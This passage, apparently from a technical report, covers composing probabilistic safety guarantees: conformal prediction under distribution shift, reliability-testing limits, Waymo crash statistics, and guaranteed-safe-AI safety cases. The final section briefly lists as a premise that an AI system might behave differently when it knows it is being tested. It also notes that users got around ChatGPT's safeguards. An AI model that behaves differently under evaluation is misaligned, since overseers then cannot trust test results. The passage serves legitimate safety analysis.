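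Calibrating only the individual modules can also leave the whole system off its intended coverage. *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (2023) found this in chains of predictive models, on both synthetic and real data. Its methods for calibrating the whole system came closer to the intended coverage at every target level.

The basic guarantee for conformal sets holds on average over calibration campaigns, so it has no separate confidence level to combine. Two modules with miss rates of 0.0025 have a combined miss rate of at most 0.005, also on average. An integrator who wants 95% confidence in the particular sets delivered must calibrate each module more strictly and combine the confidence levels as above.

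Connecting the modules can also invalidate the calibration. Suppose the detector team calibrated on crossings recorded with an old planner that drove close to people. A new planner that stays outside the prediction sets keeps a greater distance, so people appear smaller in the camera images and the detector's errors change. Bastani notes that any change to a control policy alters the situations the system visits. The detector team can recalibrate on crossings recorded with the new planner, but if the new margins are wider, the planner will drive differently again.

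## Guarantees that hold under distribution shift

The detector team's bound of 0.005 applies to crossings drawn from the distribution the team tested on. If the vehicle meets a different distribution in use, which engineers call distribution shift, the bound may be false. More tests on the original distribution would only give a more precise figure for that distribution. The shift can come from outside the system, as when the operator moves to a new city, winter arrives or the vehicle leaves the simulator for a real road. The system can also cause it, as when a new planner changes the images the detector receives.

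External distribution shift can occur even when people try to prevent it. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites researchers who followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks. Published models' error rates were 50 to 100% higher on the new test sets.

### Ambiguity sets and three bounds

An engineer can protect a guarantee against shift by requiring it to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set, which usually contains all distributions within a chosen distance, the radius, of the tested one. Let $P_0$ be the tested distribution, $P$ the one in use, and $p_0$ and $p$ the failure probabilities under each. The largest possible $p$ depends on how the engineer measures distance.

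The total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P_0$ give to any event. Failure is an event, so

$$p \le p_0 + \varepsilon$$

for a radius of $\varepsilon$. With $p_0 = 0.0001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the failure probability can reach 0.0101. It does so if failures replace 1% of the crossings that used to be safe.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over crossings drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of $P(z)/P_0(z)$. To find the worst case, sort the crossings into failures and successes. Sorting discards information, and by the data-processing inequality this never increases the divergence. For a radius of $\rho$, the failure probability must therefore satisfy

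$$p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0} \le \rho.$$

With $p_0 = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the largest solution is about 0.0038.

The third measure limits the likelihood ratio, so that no event is more than $\Lambda$ times as probable in use as in the tests. Then $p \le \Lambda p_0$, so a ratio of at most 10 allows a failure probability of up to 0.001.

| Ambiguity set | Tested at 0.005 | Tested at 0.0001 | Tested at 0.000001 |
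|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.0101 | 0.010001 |
| Kullback-Leibler at most 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.0038 | 0.0016 |
| Likelihood ratio at most 10 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

With a total-variation radius of 0.01, making the detector a hundred times more reliable in tests hardly changes the bound. The distance permits 1% of crossings to be replaced by arbitrary ones, and the engineer must assume that all of these are failures. Additive distances therefore destroy small probabilities, whereas a likelihood ratio preserves them up to a factor. At a tested failure probability of 0.005 the order is different, and the likelihood ratio gives the weakest bound. (Radii of different kinds are not comparable. A Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.01 admits total-variation distances of up to about 0.07.)

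Total variation has the advantage of allowing for situations that never occurred in the tests. If trams appear in 1% of crossings in the new city and the test data contained none, the likelihood ratio for trams is infinite, and so is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An engineer who assumes a ratio of at most 10 therefore assumes that no entirely new situation will occur.

### Reweighting the tests

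Engineers who know what has changed can do much better. The earlier detector fails in 0.1% of dry crossings and 4% of wet ones, so its failure probability was 0.0088 in tests with 20% wet crossings. If it moves to a town where 60% of crossings are wet and nothing else differs, its failure probability becomes $0.4 \times 0.001 + 0.6 \times 0.04 = 0.0244$.

The two weather distributions have a total-variation distance of 0.4, a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.38 and a largest likelihood ratio of 3. Even with these exact values as the radii, the bounds are 0.41, 0.18 and 0.026, respectively. The first two are much larger because they also allow for changes far worse than more rain.

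The calculation of 0.0244 assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of failure for a given input does not. Under this assumption, the team can reuse its old crossings by weighting each one by the frequency of its conditions in the new town divided by their frequency in the old data, which gives 3 for a wet crossing and 0.5 for a dry one. This is importance sampling, and it reduces precision. An estimate from 3,000 old crossings is about as precise as one from 1,000 crossings in the new town.

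Conformal prediction, which sets error margins from held-out data, can use the same weights. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the guarantee then requires a known density ratio between the old and new inputs. This ratio is easy to obtain for two kinds of weather but not for images, and Cauchois and colleagues point out that it is hard to obtain in high dimensions. They also point out that unobserved causes make pure covariate shift no more plausible than other kinds of shift. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) studies label shift, in which class proportions change but each class looks the same as before. It calculates a confidence region for the weights and uses the largest margin required by any weights in that region, so uncertainty about the weights makes the prediction sets larger.

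Engineers can also combine the approaches. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats a change in the inputs separately from a change in how outcomes depend on them, and reports better efficiency than using one ambiguity set for both. For the detector, this would mean reweighting for rain and keeping a small ambiguity radius for all other shifts.

### Conformal prediction over an ambiguity set

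Cauchois and colleagues proved that the conformal margin needed throughout an ambiguity set is a higher percentile of the calibration errors than the ordinary margin. This percentile depends only on the set's radius and the miss rate, whatever the error distribution. If the true shift exceeds the radius, the guaranteed coverage falls gradually.

Protecting against distribution shift takes more calibration data. Without this protection, the detector team needs 199 crossings for a finite margin at a miss rate of 0.005. If the likelihood ratio can be as high as 10, the team must calibrate at 0.0005, which takes 1,999 crossings. It needs about 3,800 for a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.01 and 999 for a total-variation radius of 0.004. At a total-variation radius of 0.005 or more, the margin is infinite however much data the team has, because the permitted shift alone can account for the whole miss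 rate.

In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues apply the method to monitors that predict, while a system is running, whether it will satisfy a formula in signal temporal logic, such as "always above 60 feet during this interval". In their F-16 example, the random noise in the aircraft's recorded height has a standard deviation of 3 in the design data and 3.5 in deployment. They estimate the total-variation distance between the prediction errors at 0.142, aim for 80% coverage and calibrate on 2,000 trajectories. The ordinary method uses the 1,601st smallest error as its margin, and the robust method uses the 1,885th. Only the robust method reached 80% coverage, though a more cautious variant of the monitor, which bounds every part of the formula separately, reached it even without the correction.

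The second experiment shows how coarse these distances are. A simulated robot arm picks up a box whose starting position varies over a square with 20 cm sides, and in the shifted version the square moves by 1 cm along both axes. The two squares overlap by only about 90%, so the total-variation distance between starting positions is already about 0.10. Some new positions never occurred before, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. A guarantee that allows for this much distance between trajectory distributions therefore couldn't be much stronger than 90%, although the arm's task has barely changed. Measuring the distance between the distributions of prediction errors avoids this problem, since errors may hardly change when positions do. But engineers can only observe those errors if they know the true outcomes.

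*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) handles such cases better because its ambiguity set allows both small changes in every run and large changes in a few. Suppose a new camera mount adds up to 5 cm to every position error, and 0.1% of crossings may change arbitrarily. With 1,999 calibration crossings and a miss rate of 0.005, the margin grows from the tenth largest error to the eighth largest error plus 5 cm, which a planner could probably tolerate.

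*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a kind of generative neural network, to produce data for planning in changed environments. It then applies robust conformal prediction to cover the differences between the generated data and the real distribution. The radius can be smaller because it has to cover only the generator's errors, but the guarantee still requires a bound on those errors.

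### Verification with sets of probabilities

Model checkers can also use ambiguity sets. Given a set of possible distributions for each transition, they find the worst combination. In the model of TaxiNet, the network for steering aircraft along taxiways, the most likely route off the taxiway had a probability of about 0.009. If each row of the perception model may be off by a total-variation distance of 0.05, the probabilities of the route's three errors rise from 0.27, 0.20 and 0.17 to 0.32, 0.25 and 0.22, and the route's probability roughly doubles to about 0.018. The bound remains useful because the error probabilities are large relative to the radius.

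According to *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, existing perception models and perception contracts had not been studied under a change in the visual distribution. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* partly addresses this gap with proof rules that bound the error probability for any sequence of known scenarios, such as bright and dark stretches of taxiway in an unpredictable order. The rules cover switches between known scenarios but not gradual change.

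### Shift that the planner causes

When the planner changes what the detector sees, the shift can be large. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) simulates a robot that navigates with a learned detector calibrated for average performance. Raising one weight in the planner's cost function from 1 to 10 increased misdetections from 54% to 64%. It also increased the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the states the robot visited and those used for calibration, from 2.09 to 2.72. Collisions fell from 14% to 2%, so misdetection rates alone do not determine safety. A divergence of 2.09 would allow a failure probability of 0.0001 to rise to 0.29, so an ambiguity set large enough to cover this loop of planner and detector would give a bound too loose to be useful.

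The paper's own calibration method kept misdetections at 0% and 2% for the two weights, with no collisions. Its guarantee is meant to hold for any planner parameters. One way to obtain such a guarantee is to score each calibration environment by the detector's largest error over all viewpoints in it. No planner can then encounter a larger error in that environment, but a single difficult viewpoint may widen the margin everywhere.

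People also react to the vehicle. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study a car whose plan affects how a pedestrian walks. In round $j$, the engineers run the current plan $\pi_j$ many times and calculate the margin $q_j$ that covers the errors in predicting the pedestrian's path. Before changing the plan, they add an allowance for the pedestrian's reaction, so the next margin must satisfy

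$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert.$$

The constant $\beta$ limits how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the car's control inputs. The new plan depends on the new margin, so the inequality is circular. To solve it, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the plan responds to the margin at a limited rate, which bounds the allowance by $\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j|$. When the margin shrinks, the smallest safe value is

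$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

If the current margin is 2 metres, the data support a margin of 0.8 metres, and $\kappa = 0.5$, then the next margin is 1.2 metres. The margin moves towards 0.8 metres over several rounds.

In a simulation with a 90% coverage target, this method kept its coverage while the margin settled near 0.78. Recalibrating each round without the allowance let coverage fall to almost zero in early rounds, and coverage recovered only once the margin stopped changing. Two methods that kept their initial calibration used a margin of 0.54, and their coverage also collapsed. In a second study with simulated drones, every method avoided collisions because the other drones had learned to keep clear, so it gives little evidence about which method is safer.

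The guarantee depends on $\beta$, and nobody has proven a limit on how strongly pedestrians react to a car. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues let engineers estimate $\beta$ from data, but the estimate then becomes another assumption of the contract. For a miss rate of 0.005 at 95% confidence, the method also needs more than 59,915 runs in every round, and over 20 rounds the 5% chances of a misleading calibration add up to 100%. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies a similar offset to controllers and also assumes a known bound on how much a policy change can alter the score.

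Other papers make different assumptions about the loop. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls the effect "endogenous distribution shift" and looks for a margin at which the controller and the behaviour around it stop changing each other. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) treats the shift as covariate shift, meaning that the planner changes which states occur but not how large the prediction errors are in a given state. Engineers can then calibrate each region of states separately. This assumption suits a camera's errors better than errors in predicting a pedestrian who reacts to the planner's actions.

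*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) avoids the problem by testing the finished controller on new trajectories. If none of them fail, the bound for clean runs applies. Of these approaches, this one seems the safest for a vehicle whose planner rarely changes. But each new planner requires testing the whole system again, which contracts between modules were meant to avoid.

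### Composing robust contracts

Suppose the three modules' failure probabilities, which add up to 0.008, refer to one common distribution of crossings, and only the environment changes. The modules then need just one ambiguity set. The planner needs none of its own because, by the data-processing inequality, an unchanged detector's reports shift no further than the scenes do. The integrator should add the failure probabilities first and allow for the shift afterwards:

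| Ambiguity set for crossings | Add first, then shift | Shift each module, then add |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| Kullback-Leibler at most 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Likelihood ratio at most 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Shifting each module separately counts the same 1% of changed crossings three times.

If the teams tested on different distributions, each team needs its own radius, measured from its test distribution to the conditions in use. With total variation, these radii add. If the brake team tested only in summer and a quarter of the vehicle's work is in winter, the team's radius is at least 0.25, and the brake controller's bound rises from 0.001 to at least 0.251.

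The modules' sets may not even overlap. The composed contract assumes that the distribution in use lies within every module's set. Suppose the detector's set contains every distribution within 0.1 of a winter distribution, the brakes' set contains every distribution within 0.1 of a summer one, and no distribution lies in both. The composed contract is then true but guarantees nothing, and an integrator who copied only the three numbers would not notice the conflict. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that components' probabilistic guarantees must keep their assumptions about input distributions when engineers compose them.

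The modules themselves can change too, as when brakes wear or a supplier retrains the detector. Each module then has a set of possible behaviours given its inputs, and the integrator needs to bound the distance for the whole vehicle. Results on Bayesian networks, which describe a joint distribution by how each variable depends on its direct causes, provide such bounds. *Square Hellinger Subadditivity for Bayesian Networks and its Applications to Identity Testing* (2016) bounds both total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence by sums over the parts of the network. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) gives the constants when engineers measure each part's distance on its inputs and outputs together. The vehicle's Kullback-Leibler radius is then the sum of the parts' radii, and its total variation radius is twice the sum. For example, three Kullback-Leibler radii of 0.01 give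 the vehicle a radius of 0.03, which could raise its failure probability from 0.008 to 0.038.

Likelihood ratios multiply instead. If three modules can each double the probability of some behaviour, the combined ratio can reach 8. A ratio of 1.1 per step grows to more than a trillion over the 300 steps of a crossing. Ratios therefore work well for describing a single change in how often conditions occur, but poorly for small changes that can happen at every step.

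### Where the radius comes from

All these bounds assume a radius, but before deployment nobody has data from the distribution the radius is supposed to cover. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier monitors to drone swarms. It acknowledges that the radius is often not exactly known and treats it as a parameter that makes the method more robust, as in robust control. To validate their methods, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues estimate the radius from trajectories of both the original and the shifted system. A team with such data hardly needs a radius, because it can apply ordinary conformal prediction directly to the shifted trajectories. At 80% coverage, that can produce a finite margin from four trajectories, whereas the earlier robot-arm experiment used 800 shifted trajectories to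 estimate the radius.

Unlabelled field data are much easier to collect than labelled data, since a vehicle records images all day and only the labels require people. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage using distances between score distributions, and uses unlabelled data from the new distribution to reduce that loss. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) measures the benefit of unlabelled data in image classification, with 20 labelled examples from a shifted source and 20,000 unlabelled ones from the target. On three shifted datasets, the average coverage error fell from 9.4 to 8.6, from 4.9 to 3.1 and from 5.8 to 3.1 percentage points. Calibration with full information would have left an error of 0.3 points.

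Unlabelled data also cannot reveal every kind of shift. If a fault delays the camera by 0.2 seconds, the images look the same as before, but a person walking at 1.5 metres a second is 30 cm from where the detector reports them. Only a comparison with true positions would expose the fault.

Cauchois and colleagues estimate a radius without new data. They search the calibration data for the group of inputs, above a minimum size, on which the predictor does worst, and choose a radius large enough to maintain coverage on that group. They call the approach well motivated but heuristic. It would protect the detector against more rain if the tests included rain, but it can't account for conditions the tests left out.

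In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) propose monitoring safety directly instead of detecting shift, and helping the system recover instead of switching it off. They argue that shift detectors needlessly flag changes the system can handle. Monitoring does not need a radius, but it can only react to a shift that has already begun, so it complements an advance guarantee rather than replacing it.

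An engineer can also start from a claim, then calculate and report the largest radius of shift at which it still holds. Cauchois and colleagues prove that each conformal margin corresponds to such a radius, and the same calculation works for a failure probability. After 3,000 clean crossings, the detector team has an upper bound of 0.001 on the failure probability, and its contract allows 0.005. The claim therefore holds for shifts of up to 0.004 in total-variation distance, 0.004 in Kullback-Leibler divergence or 5 in likelihood ratio.

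The ratio is the easiest of these to discuss with an operator. If 20% of the independently drawn test crossings were wet, no change in the weather can make wet crossings more than five times as common. The contract therefore still holds in a town where it always rains, provided that the rain and all other conditions there resemble those in the tests. If the tests included no fog, the ratio for fog is infinite, and the team has to test in fog or exclude it from the contract.

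## How strong composed bounds are and how strong they need to be

The methods described so far can take the delivery vehicle from its test campaigns to a claim about an hour of work. Suppose all three teams draw their crossings from one operating distribution, with adequate light, a clean camera and normal grip. The planner team tests across the whole range of position errors that the detector's contract allows. Each team fixes its number of crossings in advance, so that a campaign without failures supports its limit at 99% confidence:

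| Tested | Limit per crossing | Confidence | Clean crossings needed | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.005 | 99% | 919 | 7.7 hours |
| Planner | 0.002 | 99% | 2,301 | 19.2 hours |
| Brake controller | 0.001 | 99% | 4,603 | 38.4 hours |
| All three, composed | 0.008 | 97% | 7,823 | 65.2 hours |
| Finished vehicle, tested whole | 0.008 | 97% | 437 | 3.6 hours |

The limits add up to 0.008. Each of the three campaigns has a 1% chance of being misleading, which leaves 97% confidence in that total. The modules need 18 times as many clean crossings as the finished vehicle because each must meet a stricter limit at a higher confidence.

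A vehicle that makes one crossing after another completes 120 an hour. Summing the bound of 0.008 per crossing gives a bound of 0.96 on the probability that the vehicle breaks a contract during the hour, which is valid but nearly useless because it allows a violation in almost every hour. If the crossings were independent and each failed with probability 0.008, the hourly probability would be 0.62, which is still high. At 125 crossings the sum reaches 1 and the bound becomes vacuous. Distribution shift weakens the bounds further. With a total-variation radius of 0.01, the bound per crossing rises to 0.018 and the hourly bound to 2.2.

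### What composition gives in return

In the earlier example, a test crossing cost 25 units for the detector, 4 for the planner and 1 for the brake controller, so the three campaigns cost about 36,800 units. If a crossing with the finished vehicle, on a closed track with dummy pedestrians, costs 100 units, the 437 crossings cost 43,700. The modular tests are then slightly cheaper, even though they require more crossings.

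The difference grows when a module changes. If the detector team retrains its network five times, the five extra detector campaigns bring the modular total to about 152,000 units, while six campaigns with the finished vehicle take about 262,000. A new brake controller needs only 4,600 units of new tests. These reductions require that the other contracts still hold after the change and that whole-vehicle tests take many units. In a simulator where a whole crossing takes less than 53 units, retesting the vehicle takes fewer units than retesting the detector alone.

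Composition also lets the integrator use evidence other than tests. If the planner team proves its guarantee, the planner's 2,301 crossings are unnecessary and its 0.002 term drops out of the sum, so the system bound falls to 0.006 at 98% confidence.

### Which weaknesses matter most

Five things weaken the vehicle's bound, and their effects differ greatly in size:

| Source of weakness | Comparison | Factor in the bound |
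|---|---|---|
| Horizon | One hour instead of one crossing | 120 |
| Number of trials | The detector's limit against the true rate of a detector with a 90% chance of a clean campaign | 44 |
| Number of modules | Three modules against the whole vehicle, with 437 clean crossings for each | 4 |
| Dependence | Sum of the three limits against the largest of them | 1.6 |
| Confidence | 99.9% for each module instead of 99% | 1.5 |

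The horizon matters most, and much of its effect is real because risk accumulates over time. The horizon factor drops out only when the requirement uses the same unit as the tests, such as one crossing. The length of the working day also doesn't affect a requirement stated as a rate per hour.

The factor of 44 shows that, with 919 crossings, the bound depends more on the size of the campaign than on the detector. More trials lower the bound until it approaches the true failure rate. For a detector that misses somebody once in 10,000 crossings, a million crossings would contain about 100 failures and give a bound of about 0.00013, which more testing could lower only to 0.0001.

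A fourth module at 0.001 would raise the vehicle's bound to 0.009, while one at 0.00001 would hardly change it. Adding modules also makes the system harder to analyse. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that reliability analysis is tractable only if a single model contains few interacting components and their failures interact in simple ways.

Dependence changes the bound for a chain by at most a factor equal to the number of modules. It matters far more for redundant detectors, where it changed the bound by a factor of a thousand in the earlier example.

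Confidence is the easiest to improve, but improving it further is not worthwhile once other doubts are larger. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator misrepresents how people walk, reducing the sampling error from 1% to 0.1% achieves little.

### Required failure rates

The best-known strict requirement comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular, AC 25.1309-1A, under which catastrophic failure conditions should occur fewer than $10^{-9}$ times per hour of operation. This limit is less extreme than it sounds, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a critical system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

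The figure excludes software faults. DO-178, the aviation industry's guidance on software, gives no numerical limit for them, on the grounds that no available method could estimate such low probabilities with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini read this as admitting that a very low failure probability is necessary and then certifying the software by another method that is insufficient.

Road-vehicle standards leave a similar gap. ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than $10^{-8}$ failures per hour for the most dangerous functions, but the target covers only random hardware faults, not design faults or the errors of a trained network. IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest safety level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that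 such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A driverless car also has to compete with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, give US rates for 2013, which cover all motor vehicles. The table converts them to hours at the average speed of 25 miles an hour that the report assumes for a test fleet:

| Benchmark | Rate | Rate per hour | Failure-free operation needed at 95% confidence |
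|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes, US roads | 190 per 100 million miles | 0.000048 | 1.6 million miles |
| Reported injuries, US roads | 77 per 100 million miles | 0.000019 | 3.9 million miles |
| Deaths, US roads | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 0.00000027 | 275 million miles (11 million hours) |
| Catastrophic failure, civil aircraft | – | 0.000000001 | 3 billion hours |

The delivery vehicle's hourly bound of 0.96 is about 50,000 times the human injury rate, although a broken contract does not always injure someone. Even if only one broken contract in 1,000 did, the bound on injuries would be about 0.001 per hour, still 50 times the human rate.

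### Why testing alone cannot reach the strictest rates

The last column of the table is optimistic because it uses the formula for clean runs. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and any death on the way would lengthen the test. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes 11 billion miles, and detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion. They conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test driving before they release a car.

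The aviation requirement is much further out of reach. Butler and Finelli (1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*) consider a system whose probability of failure on a 10-hour flight must not exceed $10^{-9}$. Engineers testing a system that only just meets this requirement would wait about $10^{10}$ hours on average, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would still wait 114 years.

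Composing modules in a chain makes this worse, because the ratio of 18 from the delivery vehicle applies again. To show a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour at 97% confidence takes 3.5 billion clean hours for the whole system and about 63 billion for three modules with the same split. Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, examine several ways around the problem:

- **Extrapolating from repairs.** Engineers can record how a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs, and project the trend. In one program the rate had fallen to 0.00077 per input after six repairs. At 10 inputs a second, the flight requirement allows only $2.8\times10^{-15}$ per input. The trend reaches this after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.
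- **Redundant versions.** Suppose three versions of a program vote once a second, and each fails with probability $10^{-6}$ per execution. If they fail independently, the system fails with probability $1.1\times10^{-8}$ per hour. Without independence, the figure can be anything up to about 0.01. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed together much more often than independence would predict. Software that fails together once in 10 million hours would probably show no joint failure in 100 years of testing, yet assuming independence could then make it look hundreds of times more reliable than it is.
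- **A good record.** If a development method has succeeded in all of 10 earlier projects, and engineers knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds in the next is 11/12. That is far too low to support a claim about one failure in a billion hours.
- **Proof.** A proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini expect that proofs may one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of none.

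Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit of testing as a rule of thumb. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for $t$ hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another $t$ hours. By the same formula, an observer who has seen the finished delivery vehicle run for 3.6 hours without failure should give it a 78% chance of completing the next hour. To expect a billion hours without failure, the observer needs either to have already seen a billion or to start with a strong prior belief, which itself needs justification.

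Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli show that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could reach the flight requirement in 16 days. A flight controller with 10 inputs a second gains nothing, because its tests take as long as real operation. Modern computers can shorten testing by running many simulated copies at once. A million copies would complete three billion hours in about four months.

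The simulator is then the weak point. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, say that as computing gets cheaper, confidence depends more on whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result are trustworthy. This seems decisive for a learned detector, because a simulator would have to reproduce everything that causes a missed pedestrian once in a billion hours, and nobody has observed most of those causes.

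In the 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini also say that their first article set no fixed limit on credible software claims, such as a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per demand, although other researchers had commonly cited it for one. They say that what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence. They still find their basic message valid, and report that some requirements have become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor must fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for Sizewell B, a British reactor, 20 years earlier.

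One remedy in the 1993 paper is to design the surrounding system so that no software needs such a figure. Under guidelines for British nuclear plants, engineers could never assume a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software, so they had to add separate protection. For the delivery vehicle, a low top speed and a soft bumper could protect pedestrians more than another million test crossings would.

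### What driverless fleets show in 2026

Kalra and Paddock compared their figures with the 1.3 million miles that Google's self-driving cars had covered by 2015. The company that grew out of that project, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most:

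| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The upper 95% bound for 3 crashes is 0.029 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. Waymo leaves out cases for which it could not obtain the police report in time, but even if the true count were 10, the bound would be 0.063. The claim that its cars are in fewer serious crashes than human drivers on these streets therefore looks secure.

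The average combines types of crash with different results. Waymo counts 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, where it would expect 93 from human drivers. For rear-end injury crashes, it counts 88 and would expect 169. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and the comparison does not adjust for the time of day.

Waymo's mileage does not yet support a claim about deaths. The total is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock, but that figure assumes no deaths. Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result. With one fatal crash, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

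Waymo's fleet could pass that distance, 435 million miles, in the first half of 2027. In June, Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet added about 50 million in the following three months. If its true rate were 80% below the 2013 national rate, the test would succeed about three times in four. The 11-billion-mile figure applies to a car only slightly safer than a human driver. The 2013 rate is a poor benchmark for city streets, so a careful comparison would use local rates.

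The total also combines many software releases, so good releases could mask a bad one. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so a release that drove for four weeks would cover about 16 million. Even with no serious crashes, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be 0.19 per million miles, barely under the human rate of 0.21. Claims about all injuries are much easier to support, because human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance. Fleet data can therefore show within weeks that a release causes a moderate rise in injuries, but only after those injuries have happened.

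Mileage on these streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways or in snow, and it doesn't show whether each module kept its contract. It is also far short of the aviation standard, since the fleet would need more than 350 years at its present pace to complete three billion hours. Waymo decides before each release whether it is safe enough, and does not treat the crash record as proof. It bases the decision on a safety case, a structured argument that draws on tests, analysis and evidence about how the company develops and operates its cars.

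## Composed guarantees in safety arguments for advanced AI

Waymo's safety case covers one kind of machine on streets its engineers know well. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have also begun to write safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have a history of using them. Tests, inspections and expert judgement can support a safety case without any overall number. Some researchers also want an upper bound on the probability of serious harm, derived much as the integrator derived 0.008 for the delivery vehicle.

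### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the best-known version of this proposal. A guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee that has three parts:

- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable.
- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
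- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

In the language of contracts, the specification is the guarantee and the world model is the assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to have to produce such a guarantee. They argue that red-teamers, people who try to provoke bad behaviour, can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the state of AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

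The argument has five premises, and writing it as an inequality shows where each one enters. Let $H$ be the event that the system causes serious harm in use, and $V$ the event that it violates its specification. Harm can occur with or without a violation, so

$$P(H) \le P(H \cap \neg V) + P(V).$$

Call the first term $g$, the probability of harm that the specification overlooks. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total-variation distance between what happens in use and what the world model or test distribution predicts. If a violation requires at least one part of the system to fail, and part $i$ fails with probability at most $p_i$ in the model, then

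$$P(H) \le g + \varepsilon + \sum_i p_i.$$

| Premise | Its role in the bound |
|---|---|
| Harm can be specified | Keeps $g$ small |
| A world model or test distribution represents deployment | Keeps $\varepsilon$ small |
| Each part's bound is small enough | Keeps the sum of the $p_i$ small |
| Dependence is bounded | Lets several safeguards count for more than the best one alone |
| The system does not behave differently because someone is testing it | Lets a $p_i$ from tests apply in use |

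A perfect proof makes every $p_i$ zero and leaves $g$ and $\varepsilon$ as they were.

### Specifying harm

Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself believes is harmful, but, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably extract the beliefs of a black-box neural network.

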